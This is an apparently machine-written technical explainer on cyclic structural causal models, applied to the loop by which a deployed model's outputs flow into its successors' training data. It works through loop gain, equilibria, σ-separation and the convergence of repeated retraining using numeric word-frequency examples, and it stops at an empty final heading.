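# Cyclic causal models of the feedback between a deployed model's outputs and its later training data

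## What is the loop between a model's outputs and its later training data?

Machine-learning models learn from data that people and, increasingly, other models have produced. A deployed model's outputs end up in web pages, chat logs and synthetic datasets (data that a model generates for training), and developers use all of these to train later models. One version's behaviour therefore helps cause the next version's behaviour. A cyclic causal model describes this loop with equations in which at least one variable affects itself through other variables.

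*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a simple example of this loop. A company trains an image tagger on public photos and the tags people gave them. Some users then post new photos with tags from the tagger, while others still tag by hand. Later the company scrapes the web again and trains a successor on the results. If the first tagger tended to label female doctors as nurses, the successor's training data now includes those mistakes, and nothing distinguishes them from human labels. A retraining round is one pass of deploying a model, collecting data and training the next model. A later model's corpus is the data it learns from.

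### The channels

The tagger's labels return through the open web, the channel where a developer can record the least. A crawler collects a page and its address, but no reliable record of who or what wrote it. Developers can watermark their own output in advance, but such a watermark only helps with one firm's text. Taori and Hashimoto mention Google researchers who began watermarking the company's online translations because they worried that the translation model would end up training on them.

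Logged interactions are much easier to follow. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) studies systems that suggest items, collect users' ratings and retrain on those ratings. The operator can record what the system showed, to whom and when. A chat service can keep comparable records, though only some of them reach training. Anthropic's *model training notice* lists inputs and outputs that users submit as feedback, that users have opted to share, or that the company has flagged for breaking its usage policy. When a developer deliberately generates synthetic data, the records can be nearly complete, since the developer picks the generating model, the prompts and the filter.

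The loop is more complicated when it includes other developers' models. QuillBot's *How was your training data acquired* attributes the company's synthetic data to both internal and third-party models. Anthropic lists synthetic data "generated by other models" among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a phrase that doesn't specify whose models they were. Text from one firm's model can train a second firm's model, whose text then trains the first firm's next model, and neither firm has records of the whole loop.

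Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists many sources of training data for Claude Opus 5: a public archive of web pages, the company's own crawler, chats and coding sessions that users allowed the company to use, employees' work with internal models, and synthetic data. It identifies the models that generated the synthetic data only by type, not by name. It gives a single size bracket for all text, more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments), and does not break it down by source. Outsiders therefore cannot use the summary to work out the model share α, the fraction of newly added data that a model produced.

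### Causal vocabulary from a market

Economists have long studied a loop of this kind, in which the price of a good affects how much of it people buy, and how much people buy affects the price. For example, buyers might want q = 100 − 2p units a day when the price is p, and sellers who face a demand of q units might charge p = q − 10. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes. Adding a disturbance term to each equation, to represent all the causes it omits, makes the pair a structural causal model (SCM).

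An equation in an SCM describes a mechanism that keeps working when something else in the system changes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this property autonomy. They warn that real systems do not always have it, since a treatment may also change how patients behave or how they report the outcome. Their definition does not rule out cycles.

The market's equilibrium is a price of 30 and a quantity of 40, the only pair of numbers that satisfies both equations. *Instrumental Variables* (2014), which works through a fish market example, assumes that each day's observed price is the only price at which demand equals supply. It treats how buyers and sellers reach that price as a separate question. For retraining, an equilibrium is a state that another round of retraining would leave unchanged.

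An intervention from outside the system replaces one variable's equation, and we then solve the equations again. If a regulator fixes the price at 20, p = 20 replaces the sellers' equation, and the buyers' equation gives a demand of 60.

When someone deliberately changes a price or an output, the result can differ from the pattern in observed data. In 1914 the economist Henry Moore observed that the price of pig iron rose when output rose, and called this a law of demand. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) describes the reply that Wright, also an economist, published a year later. Wright argued that manufacturers who doubled or quadrupled their output in the hope of a matching rise in price would think poorly of Moore's forecasting. Price and output had risen together because good business conditions raised demand, which raised both. A confounder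 is a common cause like this, which makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other.

When demand and supply both shift from year to year, the recorded prices and quantities trace neither curve, so more years of records would not have helped Moore. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, under the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. If it is not identifiable, no sample is large enough to determine it. Wright looked for something, such as the weather, that shifts the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. Economists now call such a source of variation an instrument.

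### Two equations for one word

The same apparatus fits a model and its corpus. Let θ be the rate at which a model uses some particular word, in occurrences per million words, and let c be the rate of that word in the corpus. Such rates can differ enormously between people and models. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) counted "emphasize" 16 times in human text and 5,180 times in model text, over 100,000 continuations; for "the" the counts were 47,458 and 54,692. The running example is

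c = bθ + w

θ = ac + u

where w is the human contribution and u is training error. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, discusses a pair of exactly this form, which the economist Trygve Haavelmo analysed in 1943. Haavelmo showed that the coefficient a is not the slope one would get by plotting θ against c in observed data. It is the result of an experiment: set the corpus's rate from outside, raise it by one, and a is the change in the model's rate. Likewise b is the change in the corpus when somebody raises the model's rate by one and leaves everything else alone.

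In practice, a depends on the training procedure. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses an idealised language model whose next-token probabilities equal those of its training data, so a = 1 and u = 0. Removing duplicates, filtering, fine-tuning and the way a system picks its words can all move a away from 1.

The coefficient b equals the model share α if model text enters the corpus unedited and nobody imitates it. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) simulates a house-price estimator that retrains on the prices users pay. Each user pays the estimated price, plus or minus some noise, with probability p, and otherwise pays the original price. On the simulation's logarithmic scale, raising an estimate by one unit raises the expected price paid by p, so b = p.

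Model outputs can also reach later training data indirectly, when people imitate them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reviews evidence from about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks that the use of "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies", all words that ChatGPT overproduces, rose abruptly after its release. Speech that people picked up from a model belongs in b, even though it comes from people, because w is only the part of the corpus that would stay the same if the model changed.

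"Training error" is a slightly inaccurate name for u, which covers everything besides the corpus's own rate that affects the model's rate. The same review links the overuse of such words to fine-tuning on human preferences. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of model-written text collections, found "a testament to the" 163 times per million words, mostly in text from models with instruction tuning (further training on examples of how to follow requests). The phrase was rare or absent in text from models without it. The study suggests that developers pass the phrase on when they tune their models on synthetic data from other models. If so, u and w are not independent, because a third firm's model can put the phrase both on the web, which raises w, and into a tuning set, which raises u. The third firm's model is then a realistic confounder in the running example.

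For example, suppose that half of the corpus is model text, human writers use the word 24 times per million words, and nobody imitates the model. Then b = 0.5, and w = 12 because human text fills only half of the corpus. If a = 0.8 and u = 30, the two equations have one solution, c = 45 and θ = 66.

If the model's rate rises by 10, the corpus's rate rises by 5 and the next model's by 4. The loop gain, g = ab, is the share of a small change in the model that returns to the model after one round. Here it is 0.4.

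### The loop as a cycle and as a chain

As a cycle, the running example has two variables and two arrows, θ → c → θ. Over time it needs a fresh pair of variables for each round t:

cₜ = bθₜ₋₁ + wₜ

θₜ = acₜ + uₜ

The arrows now run θ₀ → c₁ → θ₁ → c₂ → θ₂ and so on, and none of them points back, because a model's output cannot enter the corpus that model has already learned from. Krauth and colleagues draw their recommender both ways, as a loop between recommendations and ratings and, next to it, as the same loop unrolled into a chain.

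The chain gives the word's rate in the corpus and in the model at each round. The first corpus contains no model text and has a rate of 24, so the first model's rate is 0.8 × 24 + 30 = 49.2. When half of the next corpus is that model's text, the corpus rate rises to 36.6 and the second model's rate to 59.3. A round later, the rates are 41.6 and 63.3. The cycle gives only the end point, 45 for the corpus and 66 for the model, so it describes the real system only to the extent that the system has approached that point.

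The chain can also represent an intervention in a single round. If a developer suppresses the word by 10 in one version and then stops, the next model is lower by 4 and the one after by 1.6. In the cycle, an intervention is permanent. If θ is held at 56, then c = 0.5 × 56 + 12 = 40. The chain also has the technical advantage of always having exactly one solution. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, point out that this is true of any SCM without cycles, whereas one with a cycle may have no solution or several.

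Cycles are still legitimate if they are formalised properly, according to the 2025 essay on Wright, and simultaneous equations may describe the limit of a process that has no cycle at any single moment. Two coefficients then represent an indefinitely long chain. Modelling the chain itself requires a separate observation for every round, and a developer with five generations of a model has only five. The chain also gives no long-run prediction without an assumption about how a and b behave in future rounds.

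In the two-variable cycle, successive corpora, and the models that learn from them, would resemble each other even with b = 0, because human writing habits persist and so w₁ resembles w₂. Krauth and colleagues represent a similar persistence by drawing an arrow from users' true preferences, which nobody observes, to the ratings at every time step.

### Existence, strength and harm

Whether the loop exists, how strong it is, and whether it does damage are separate questions that people often conflate. In the running example, the loop exists if neither a nor b is zero. Model text in the corpus is not enough to establish a loop. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) separates the effect of the loop from that of model text in a small setting, using language models of 125 million and 760 million parameters that keep updating their weights as they work through a long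 text. In one condition, the updated model generated the text it learned from next. In the other, a frozen copy of the initial model generated all the text, so nothing the learner picked up could affect what it read later. Both learners trained on model text, but freezing the generator removed 98.3% of the harm in the smaller model and 98.8% in the larger, even though the learner with the frozen generator moved farther from its initial weights. The comparison covers only six books and updates the model after every chunk of text, which is very different from retraining on the web, but the same design applies to retraining because it keeps the model share unchanged and removes the arrow from θ to c.

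The strength of the loop is the size of g, and a strong loop can be harmless. If a = 1, u = 0 and nine-tenths of the corpus is model text, then b = 0.9, w = 2.4 and g = 0.9. The equilibrium is 24, which is the human rate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* likewise finds that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training amid abundant synthetic data. But a high gain magnifies errors. If u = 1 instead of 0, the model settles at 34, ten above the human rate.

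Conversely, overuse does not prove feedback. In the earlier example, the model's rate ends up 42 above the human rate of 24, but the first model was already 25.2 above it, before any of its text had returned to the training data.

Whether feedback is harmful depends on a standard that the equations do not contain. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of health workers who could equally be doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses. A tagger that assigns labels in proportion calls two-thirds of new cases nurses and keeps the ratio the same, but one that always picks the more likely label calls them all nurses and increases the imbalance. Sometimes the feedback is the purpose of the prediction. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe American school districts that predict which pupils may not graduate so that they can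 help them graduate.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't reliably show which case applies. In Khritankov's simulation, the estimator's score on held-out sales rose towards a perfect 1.0 over the rounds, and rose faster the more users followed the estimates. The held-out sales came from the same users, whose prices had moved towards the predictions.

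## What does a causal model that contains a cycle mean?

The running example has no natural starting point, because the corpus's rate c depends on the model's rate θ, and θ depends on c. In a causal model without a cycle, one can start with the variables that have no causes in the model and compute the rest in turn. A cyclic model only gives conditions that all its variables must satisfy at once. Bongers and colleagues mention that such conditions can be the equations that hold in the equilibrium states of a system that changes over time. The cyclic model of retraining also describes equilibrium states, but of a system that changes in retraining rounds rather than in continuous time.

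### The formal definition

Bongers and colleagues define an SCM as a tuple ⟨I, J, 𝒳, ℰ, f, P⟩. I indexes the endogenous variables, which the equations determine, and J indexes the exogenous variables, or disturbances. 𝒳 and ℰ are the sets of values these variables can take. The function f computes each endogenous variable from the others and the disturbances, and P is the probability distribution of the disturbances. In the running example, θ and c are endogenous, u and w are exogenous, all values are real numbers, and f(θ, c, u, w) = (ac + u, bθ + w).

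The definition requires the disturbances to be independent of each other. Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models*, note that this assumption excludes no models, because an influence shared by two disturbances can be made an exogenous variable of its own that enters both equations. In retraining, for example, a third firm's model can affect both u and w, and its influence can be represented this way.

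A solution is a pair of random variables (X, E) in which the disturbances E have the distribution P and the endogenous values X satisfy X = f(X, E) with probability one. The equations hold simultaneously and do not specify an order of events.

Bongers and colleagues leave the solution out of the six objects in their definition of an SCM because an intervention changes f, and the new equations may have no solution. Even then, the changed model is still an SCM, and one can still ask what a further intervention would do to it.

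### None, one or many solutions

An acyclic model always has exactly one solution because its variables have an order in which causes come before effects. Substituting each equation into the later ones in that order leaves only disturbances on the right-hand side. The variables in a cycle have no such order, so substitution leads back to the starting variable.

In an example from Bongers and colleagues, the equations x₁ = x₂ + e² and x₂ = x₁ contradict each other unless the disturbance e is zero. If the first equation is x₁ = x₂ − x₂² + e² instead, there are two solutions, one with both variables equal to e and one with both equal to −e. The model does not determine which solution occurs, or how often, so several probability distributions are compatible with it. Unique solvability, the property that the equations have exactly one solution for almost every value of the disturbances, removes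 this ambiguity.

For the running example, substituting the corpus equation into the model equation gives

θ = a(bθ + w) + u

(1 − g)θ = aw + u

θ = (aw + u)/(1 − g)

and, in the same way, c = (w + bu)/(1 − g). The solution is unique whenever g is not 1. With more variables, a linear model is uniquely solvable if and only if the matrix I − B is invertible, where I is now the identity matrix and B contains the coefficients. For two variables the determinant of that matrix is 1 − ab, which is 1 − g.

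Suppose that a = b = 1 and w = 0, so that g = 1 and the model learns only from its own output. The equations then reduce to θ = θ + u. If u = 0, every rate is an equilibrium, because the model reproduces whatever rate it already has. If u is not 0, no rate is an equilibrium, because every round adds u.

Even a unique solution may be meaningless. Suppose that fine-tuning makes a model use a word at twice its rate in the corpus, so a = 2, and that u = 0, b = 0.9 and w = 2.4. Then g = 1.8 and the formula gives θ = −6, a negative number of occurrences per million words. If 𝒳 contains only rates of zero or more, the same equations have no solution. The equations of the cycle alone do not determine whether successive rounds approach a solution.

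### Holding a variable and shifting a disturbance

Now let a = 1 and b = 0.24, so 24% of the corpus is model text and g = 0.24. If human writers still use the word 24 times per million words, w = 0.76 × 24 = 18.24. With u = 7.6, the equilibrium is c = 26.4 and θ = 34. The table shows how three external changes affect this equilibrium.

| Change | Corpus rate c | Model rate θ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 34.0 |
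| Hold c at 36.4 | 36.4 | 44.0 |
| Hold θ at 44 | 28.8 | 44.0 |
| Raise w by 10 | 39.6 | 47.2 |

A developer can hold c at 36.4 by adding or removing documents until the word has that rate in the corpus, which replaces the equation for c. The model's rate then rises by 10a, which is 10. It rises no further because the developer's adjustments cancel the effect of the changed model's published text on the corpus. Holding θ at 44, for example by adjusting how every version of the model selects words, replaces the equation for θ. The corpus's rate then rises by 10b, which is 2.4. Both interventions break the loop because each removes the arrow into the variable being held.

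Raising w leaves both equations in place. Suppose human writers start using the word more for reasons unrelated to any model. The corpus's rate rises by 10, which raises the model's rate by 10. That raises the corpus's rate by another 2.4, then by about 0.6, and so on. The total increase is 10 × (1 + g + g² + …), which equals 10/(1 − g), or about 13.2.

Training models on two corpora, one with 10 more occurrences per million words than the other, therefore measures a, not the long-run effect of an equal change in human writing. If b were 0.9 instead of 0.24, the experimental result would still be 10, but the long-run effect would be 100.

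Bongers and colleagues consider only perfect interventions, which fix a variable at a chosen value. Many practical measures change a mechanism instead. If a detector removes half of the model text from the corpus, b falls from 0.24 to 12/88, or about 0.136, and w rises to about 20.7 because human text makes up more of the remaining corpus. The model's equilibrium rate falls only from 34 to 32.8, because most of its excess over the human rate comes from u, which the detector does not change.

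### When an intervention removes the solution

In the two-variable loop, holding either variable always leaves exactly one solution, because it breaks the only cycle. With more cycles this can fail. Bongers and colleagues give the equations

x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

One can read x₁ as the model's rate, x₂ as the corpus's rate and x₃ as a correction by curators, who remove more instances of the word as the model uses it more. Substituting the third equation into the second gives x₂ = e₂ + e₃, and the other two values follow. If the curators stop responding to the model and fix their correction at x₃ = 1, the first two equations can both hold only if e₁ + e₂ = −1, which has probability zero when the disturbances are normally distributed. The curators' response had been offsetting a loop with a gain of exactly 1, and without it there is no equilibrium. Fixing the corpus's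 rate as well breaks the remaining cycle and restores a solution.

Forré and Mooij compare this problem to gears. Any two neighbouring gears in a ring can turn together, but a ring with an odd number of gears locks. Similarly, each mechanism in a cyclic model may be reasonable on its own while the whole model has no consistent state. This cannot happen if the equations for every subset of the variables have exactly one solution, whatever the values of the other variables. Bongers and colleagues prove that a model that meets this condition still meets it after any perfect intervention. The running example meets the condition whenever g is not 1.

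### Arrows and effects

In the graph of an SCM, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first appears in the second's equation and cannot be removed by rewriting that equation in an equivalent form. In an acyclic model, the arrow has a direct causal meaning, which we can check by holding every other variable fixed, changing the first, and seeing whether the distribution of the second changes. In a cyclic model, this comparison may be impossible. In another example from Bongers and colleagues, θ = 1 if a switch s is 0, and θ = θ + 1 otherwise. The switch could represent a decision to retrain a model on its own output, with a constant error added each time. The graph has an arrow from s to θ, but when s is not 0, the equation has no solution, so there is no second distribution to compare with the first.

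A variable can also have an effect without an arrow in the graph. If the equation is just θ = θ, every rate is a solution, and the rate of the first model in the series may determine which one the system ends up at. That initial rate does not appear in the equation, so the graph has no arrow from it.

Both difficulties come from a variable that depends on itself, but sometimes this dependence is only apparent. Eliminating the corpus from the running example gives θ = gθ + aw + u, which looks like an arrow from θ to itself. When g is not 1, this equation is equivalent to θ = (aw + u)/(1 − g), and the arrow disappears. A graph that omits the corpus is therefore acyclic even though the system contains a loop, and it still gives the right answer for every intervention on θ.

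### Reading independence from a graph

Causal graphs are useful largely because we can read independences from them and check these against data. The standard rule for reading them is d-separation. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable on the path where two arrowheads meet. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

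The chain form of the running example illustrates the rule. In θ₀ → c₁ → θ₁, the corpus c₁ is a non-collider, so once we know the word's rate in the corpus, the first model's rate gives no further information about the second's. In w₁ → c₁ ← θ₀, the corpus is a collider. Human usage and the first model's usage may be independent, but they become dependent given the corpus's rate. If a word is common in the corpus but rare in human writing, it must be common in the model's output.

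In an acyclic model, two variables that Z d-separates are independent given Z. With cycles this can fail even if the model is uniquely solvable. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, review a counterexample that Neal published in 2000. Its seven variables are all 0 or 1, and three of them, x₁, x₄ and x₅, are independent coin flips. The others form two loops:

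x₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₃ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

x₆ = s(1 − x₇) and x₇ = s x₆, where s = x₂ ⊕ x₄ ⊕ x₅

Here ⊕ is addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The first loop by itself leaves x₂ free, since either value has a matching x₃. The second loop has no solution if s = 1, because x₆ would have to equal both x₇ and 1 − x₇. So s must be 0, which forces x₂ = x₄ ⊕ x₅ and makes the solution unique. In the graph, x₂ d-separates x₄ from x₅, yet the two coins show the same face whenever x₂ = 0. This happens because requiring the second loop to have a solution constrains the first loop, against the direction of the arrows.

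### σ-separation and the four-variable cycle

The failure can occur without contradictions or binary variables. Forré and Mooij give a smooth example, a cycle x₁ → x₂ → x₃ → x₄ → x₁ in which each variable equals h of the previous variable plus an independent disturbance, where h(x) = tanh(0.9x + 0.5). The slope of h never exceeds 0.9, so the product of the four slopes is at most 0.66, and the equations always have exactly one solution.

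There are two paths between x₁ and x₃, one through x₂ and the other through x₄. Both intermediate variables are non-colliders, so x₂ and x₄ together d-separate x₁ from x₃. But x₁ and x₃ are dependent given x₂ and x₄. The reason is visible in the joint density of the four variables, where pᵢ is the density of the i-th disturbance and h′ is the slope of h:

p₁(x₁ − h(x₄)) · p₂(x₂ − h(x₁)) · p₃(x₃ − h(x₂)) · p₄(x₄ − h(x₃)) · |1 − h′(x₁)h′(x₂)h′(x₃)h′(x₄)|

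Once x₂ and x₄ have fixed values, the first two factors involve only x₁ and the next two only x₃, so x₁ and x₃ would be independent if these were the only factors. The last factor, which comes from the change of variables between the disturbances and the solution, is not a function of x₁ times a function of x₃. If the slopes at x₂ and x₄ are both 0.9, this factor is 0.34 when the slopes at x₁ and x₃ are also 0.9, but about 1 when either of those is close to zero. Steep slopes at x₁ and x₃ therefore occur together less often than they would if x₁ and x₃ were independent.

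This factor is always 1 in an acyclic model. It is constant in a linear cyclic model because the slopes do not vary, so d-separation remains valid there if the disturbances have a density. According to Bongers and colleagues, d-separation also remains valid in models with discrete variables if each loop has exactly one solution for almost every value of the disturbances, whatever the values of the other variables that feed into the loop. Neither of Neal's loops meets that condition.

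σ-separation is a more cautious rule that covers nonlinear loops. It differs from d-separation in one respect: a non-collider in Z blocks a path only if at least one of its arrows along the path points to a variable outside its own loop. (Two variables belong to the same loop if arrows lead from each to the other, possibly through further variables.) In the four-variable cycle, the arrow from x₂ to x₃ stays inside the loop, so conditioning on x₂ blocks nothing, and σ-separation correctly makes no claim that x₁ and x₃ are independent. The rule is valid for any model in which each loop is uniquely solvable on its own.

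σ-separation therefore never implies that two variables in the same loop are independent. A path of arrows runs around the loop from one to the other, and every variable along it points to another member of the loop, so no conditioning set can block the path. Suppose we split the retraining loop into stages: model, web pages, crawl, filtered corpus, and model again. In the chain for a single round, the next model is independent of the web pages given the filtered corpus, if nothing else connects them. At equilibrium, with nonlinear stages, this independence may not hold, and an analyst cannot use independence tests to work out the order of the stages.

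Variables outside the loop are easier to handle. If a benchmark score depends only on θ, the arrow from θ to the score leaves the loop. Conditioning on θ therefore separates the score from c, w and u, as in an acyclic graph.

### Further tools for cyclic models

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for replacing statements about interventions with statements about observed data. The rules allow an analyst to drop an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, and drop an intervention, respectively. Forré and Mooij (2019), in *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias*, prove all three for cyclic models, with σ-separation in place of d-separation. To apply them, one adds a variable to the graph that indicates whether somebody has set c from outside. Setting c and observing c give the same prediction of θ if conditioning on c separates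 this indicator from θ. In the running example it does not, because the indicator and θ both have arrows into c, which makes c a collider. This agrees with Haavelmo's warning that a is not the slope of θ against c in observed data. The exchange is valid for predicting the benchmark score from θ, so the score has the same distribution whether one observes a value of θ or sets θ to that value.

The same paper extends an algorithm that tries to write a causal effect as a formula in terms of observed distributions. The extended algorithm treats each loop as a block, and it returns "FAIL" for the effect of c on θ. Forré and Mooij do not claim that the extended algorithm is complete, so a failure does not in general prove that no formula exists.

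Ferradini and colleagues handle models that have several solutions, or none for some values of the disturbances, as long as every variable has finitely many possible values. They first define a probability distribution by discarding the combinations of disturbances and variables that violate an equation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. If two variables with k possible values copy each other, each of the k solutions gets probability 1/k.

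Ferradini and colleagues' graph rule, p-separation, explicitly discards the cases with no solution. It cuts each cycle at some variable, feeds a copy of that variable to its effects, and adds a check that the copy and the original agree. Two variables are p-separated if, for at least one way of cutting the graph, they are d-separated given that all the checks succeed. Take x₁ = x₂ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₄, where x₃ and x₄ are coin flips. A solution exists only if x₃ = x₄, so the two coins always agree once the other cases are discarded. d-separation on the original graph wrongly implies that the coins are independent. p-separation does not, because the check is a common effect of both coins. Ferradini and colleagues prove that p-separation is sound, meaning that every independence it implies holds in all such models, and complete, meaning that wherever it implies none, some model on the same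 graph has a dependence.

However, the probability rule is a questionable description of retraining. A real loop without an equilibrium keeps changing from round to round rather than dropping out of the data. When several equilibria exist, the system's history affects which one it reaches, so there is no reason to expect them to be equally probable.

*σ-Maximal Ancestral Graphs* (Yao and Mooij, 2025) covers how to represent a cyclic graph when some variables are hidden and the data contain only selected cases, such as web pages that passed a quality filter. Its graphs record which variables cause which others, directly or indirectly, and the σ-separations among the observed variables. Undirected edges join every pair of variables in a loop. Selection can also produce this pattern among variables that all influence whether a page passes the filter. If an arrowhead points into a member of such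 a group, selection alone cannot explain the undirected edges, and the group must be a loop.

Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Bongers and colleagues answer them by duplicating the equations, giving both copies the same disturbances and intervening on only one. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) treats interventions that add a constant to a mechanism or rescale it instead of replacing it. For example, suppose the observed values are c = 26.4 and θ = 34, with a = 1 and b = 0.24 already known. The equations then give w = 18.24 and u = 7.6. If the developer had halved the model's use of the word in every version, the second equation would have been θ = ½(c + 7.6), and the loop gain would have been 0.12. The model's rate would have been 14.7, which is less than half of 34 because the corpus would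 also have contained less of the word.

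## When does repeated retraining settle into the equilibrium a cyclic model describes?

A cyclic model can have exactly one solution that retraining never reaches. To see when retraining does reach it, we can follow the running example through successive rounds while a, b, w and u stay the same. Substituting the corpus equation into the model equation gives

θₜ = gθₜ₋₁ + aw + u

Let θ* be the equilibrium, (aw + u)/(1 − g). It satisfies θ* = gθ* + aw + u, and subtracting this from the line above gives

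θₜ − θ* = g(θₜ₋₁ − θ*) = gᵗ(θ₀ − θ*)

Each round of retraining multiplies the model's deviation from the equilibrium by g. If |g| < 1, the model approaches the equilibrium from every starting point. Otherwise, it reaches the equilibrium only if it starts there.

In the first worked example, g was 0.4 and the equilibrium was 66. The first model's rate of 49.2 is 16.8 below it, the second model's is 6.7 below, and the fifth model's is only 0.4 below. If g is negative, the rate alternates above and below the equilibrium, but it still settles as long as g is above −1. In the example where fine-tuning doubled the word's rate, g was 1.8. There the first model uses the word 48 times per million words, the second 91 times and the third 169 times, while the equations' only solution is −6.

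### From a process in time to a cyclic model

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from systems of differential equations without random disturbances. Each equation gives one variable's rate of change as a function of the current values. At equilibrium every rate of change is zero, so the differential equations become algebraic equations. A causal model also has to specify which equation belongs to which variable, because an intervention that holds a variable fixed replaces that variable's equation. An equation such as 0 = bθ + w − c could belong to either variable, so Mooij and his co-authors label each equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. They then solve it for that variable while treating the others as constants, which gives one SCM equation per variable.

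The construction works if each variable settles at a single value when all the others are held constant. The SCM predicts the effect of an intervention correctly only if the whole system also settles at a single state, from any starting point, while that intervention is in force. Weights joined by springs between two walls meet these conditions if there is friction, because whichever weights are held in place, the others come to rest at unique positions. The standard predator-prey model fails them because the two populations circle forever around the equilibrium at which both species survive.

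Different processes can lead to the same SCM. Suppose that the corpus and the model adjust gradually instead of in rounds:

dc/dt = p(bθ + w − c)

dθ/dt = q(ac + u − θ)

Here p and q are positive numbers that determine how fast each adjusts. Whatever their values, both rates of change are zero exactly when the two equations of the running example hold. Mooij and colleagues note that describing a process only by its equilibrium leaves out the speed of convergence. In this example, it also leaves out the condition for convergence. The gradual process settles whenever g is below 1, including at g = −2. Retraining in rounds does not settle at g = −2, because a deviation of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8. The cyclic model is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the system settles.

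Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, prove a result for processes that move in discrete steps, as retraining does. Their process is

Xₜ₊₁ = AXₜ + E

where X is a list of variables, A is a matrix of coefficients, and E is a list of disturbances that chance determines once and that then stay the same in every round. They assume that A is a contraction, which means that it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some fixed factor. The values of X then converge, and their limits satisfy a linear SCM that may contain cycles. If somebody holds any set of variables constant in every round, the limits have the same distribution as the solution of the SCM under the corresponding intervention. For linear processes of this kind, a cyclic SCM therefore correctly describes the limit of a chain that has no cycles.

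In the running example, the only coefficients in A are a and b. If a = 1, A is not a contraction in the original units, because a change of 1 in the corpus changes the model by 1. But the units are arbitrary. If a and b are positive and we divide θ by √(a/b), both coefficients become √g, and the rescaled A is a contraction exactly when g < 1.

A contraction remains one when we replace some of its outputs with constants, so this condition guarantees convergence after every intervention that holds variables fixed. Retraining that converges without intervention may not converge after one. Suppose that a = 1.5 and that each additional use of the word by the model adds 0.8 uses to the corpus, of which curators remove 0.6. The net addition is 0.2, so g = 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 and retraining settles. If the curators instead remove a fixed number of uses, g becomes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and retraining no longer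 settles.

The cyclic model still has exactly one solution after this intervention, but that solution gets the direction of the change wrong. If the curators remove one more use per million words than before, the solution for the deployed model's rate rises by 7.5. In actual retraining, the rate falls by a total of 1.5 after one round, 3.3 after two and about 5.5 after three, and it keeps falling.

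### Fixed and fresh disturbances

Rubenstein and colleagues interpret their cyclic SCM as describing a process that settles quickly compared with changes in its environment. Retraining is rarely that fast. By the time a developer has trained several versions of a model, people may write differently and the developer may have changed its fine-tuning data.

To see how much this matters, let e = aw + u be the combined disturbance and s² its variance. If e stays fixed while the system settles, then θ = e/(1 − g), and the variance of θ is s²/(1 − g)². If every round has a new, independent e, the variance v of θ no longer changes once v = g²v + s², which gives

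v = s²/(1 − g²)

For g = 0.5 and s = 1, the variance of θ is 4 with fixed disturbances and 1.33 with fresh ones, while the average is the same in both cases. A fixed disturbance pushes the model in the same direction every round, so its effects add up to 1 + g + g² + …, or 2, and the variance is the square of that. Fresh disturbances partly cancel, so only their variances add up, giving 1 + g² + g⁴ + …, or 1.33.

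Real disturbances may be similar from one round to the next without being identical. If values of e that are k rounds apart have correlation ρᵏ, the variance is s²(1 + ρg)/((1 − ρg)(1 − g²)). This equals the variance for fresh disturbances when ρ = 0 and for a fixed disturbance when ρ = 1.

| Loop gain g | Fresh (ρ = 0) | Persistent (ρ = 0.8) | Fixed (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
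| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.11 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 32.3 | 100 |

When one compares successive versions of a model, retraining is closer to the fresh case. The lasting parts of u and w, such as a company's instructions to the people who rate its model's answers, affect every version equally and so shift only the average. Versions differ because each has new web pages, new tuning data and new random choices during training. When one compares different words in a single version, retraining is closer to the fixed case, because each word has its own lasting u and w, and the loop has had several rounds to magnify them.

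Using the wrong formula can badly distort an estimate of the loop gain. Suppose a developer knows s = 1 and finds a variance of 1.33 between versions. The formula for fresh disturbances gives the correct loop gain of 0.5, but the formula for fixed disturbances gives 0.13.

Fresh disturbances keep the model from ever settling, but when |g| < 1 the effect of its starting rate still fades. If two series of models start from different rates and face the same disturbances, the difference between them is multiplied by g each round. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves a more general version, in which the strength of the feedback may also change from round to round as long as it stays below some limit less than 1. The models approach a regular pattern if conditions repeat regularly, but there may be no single equilibrium to approach if conditions vary arbitrarily.

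### Performative stability

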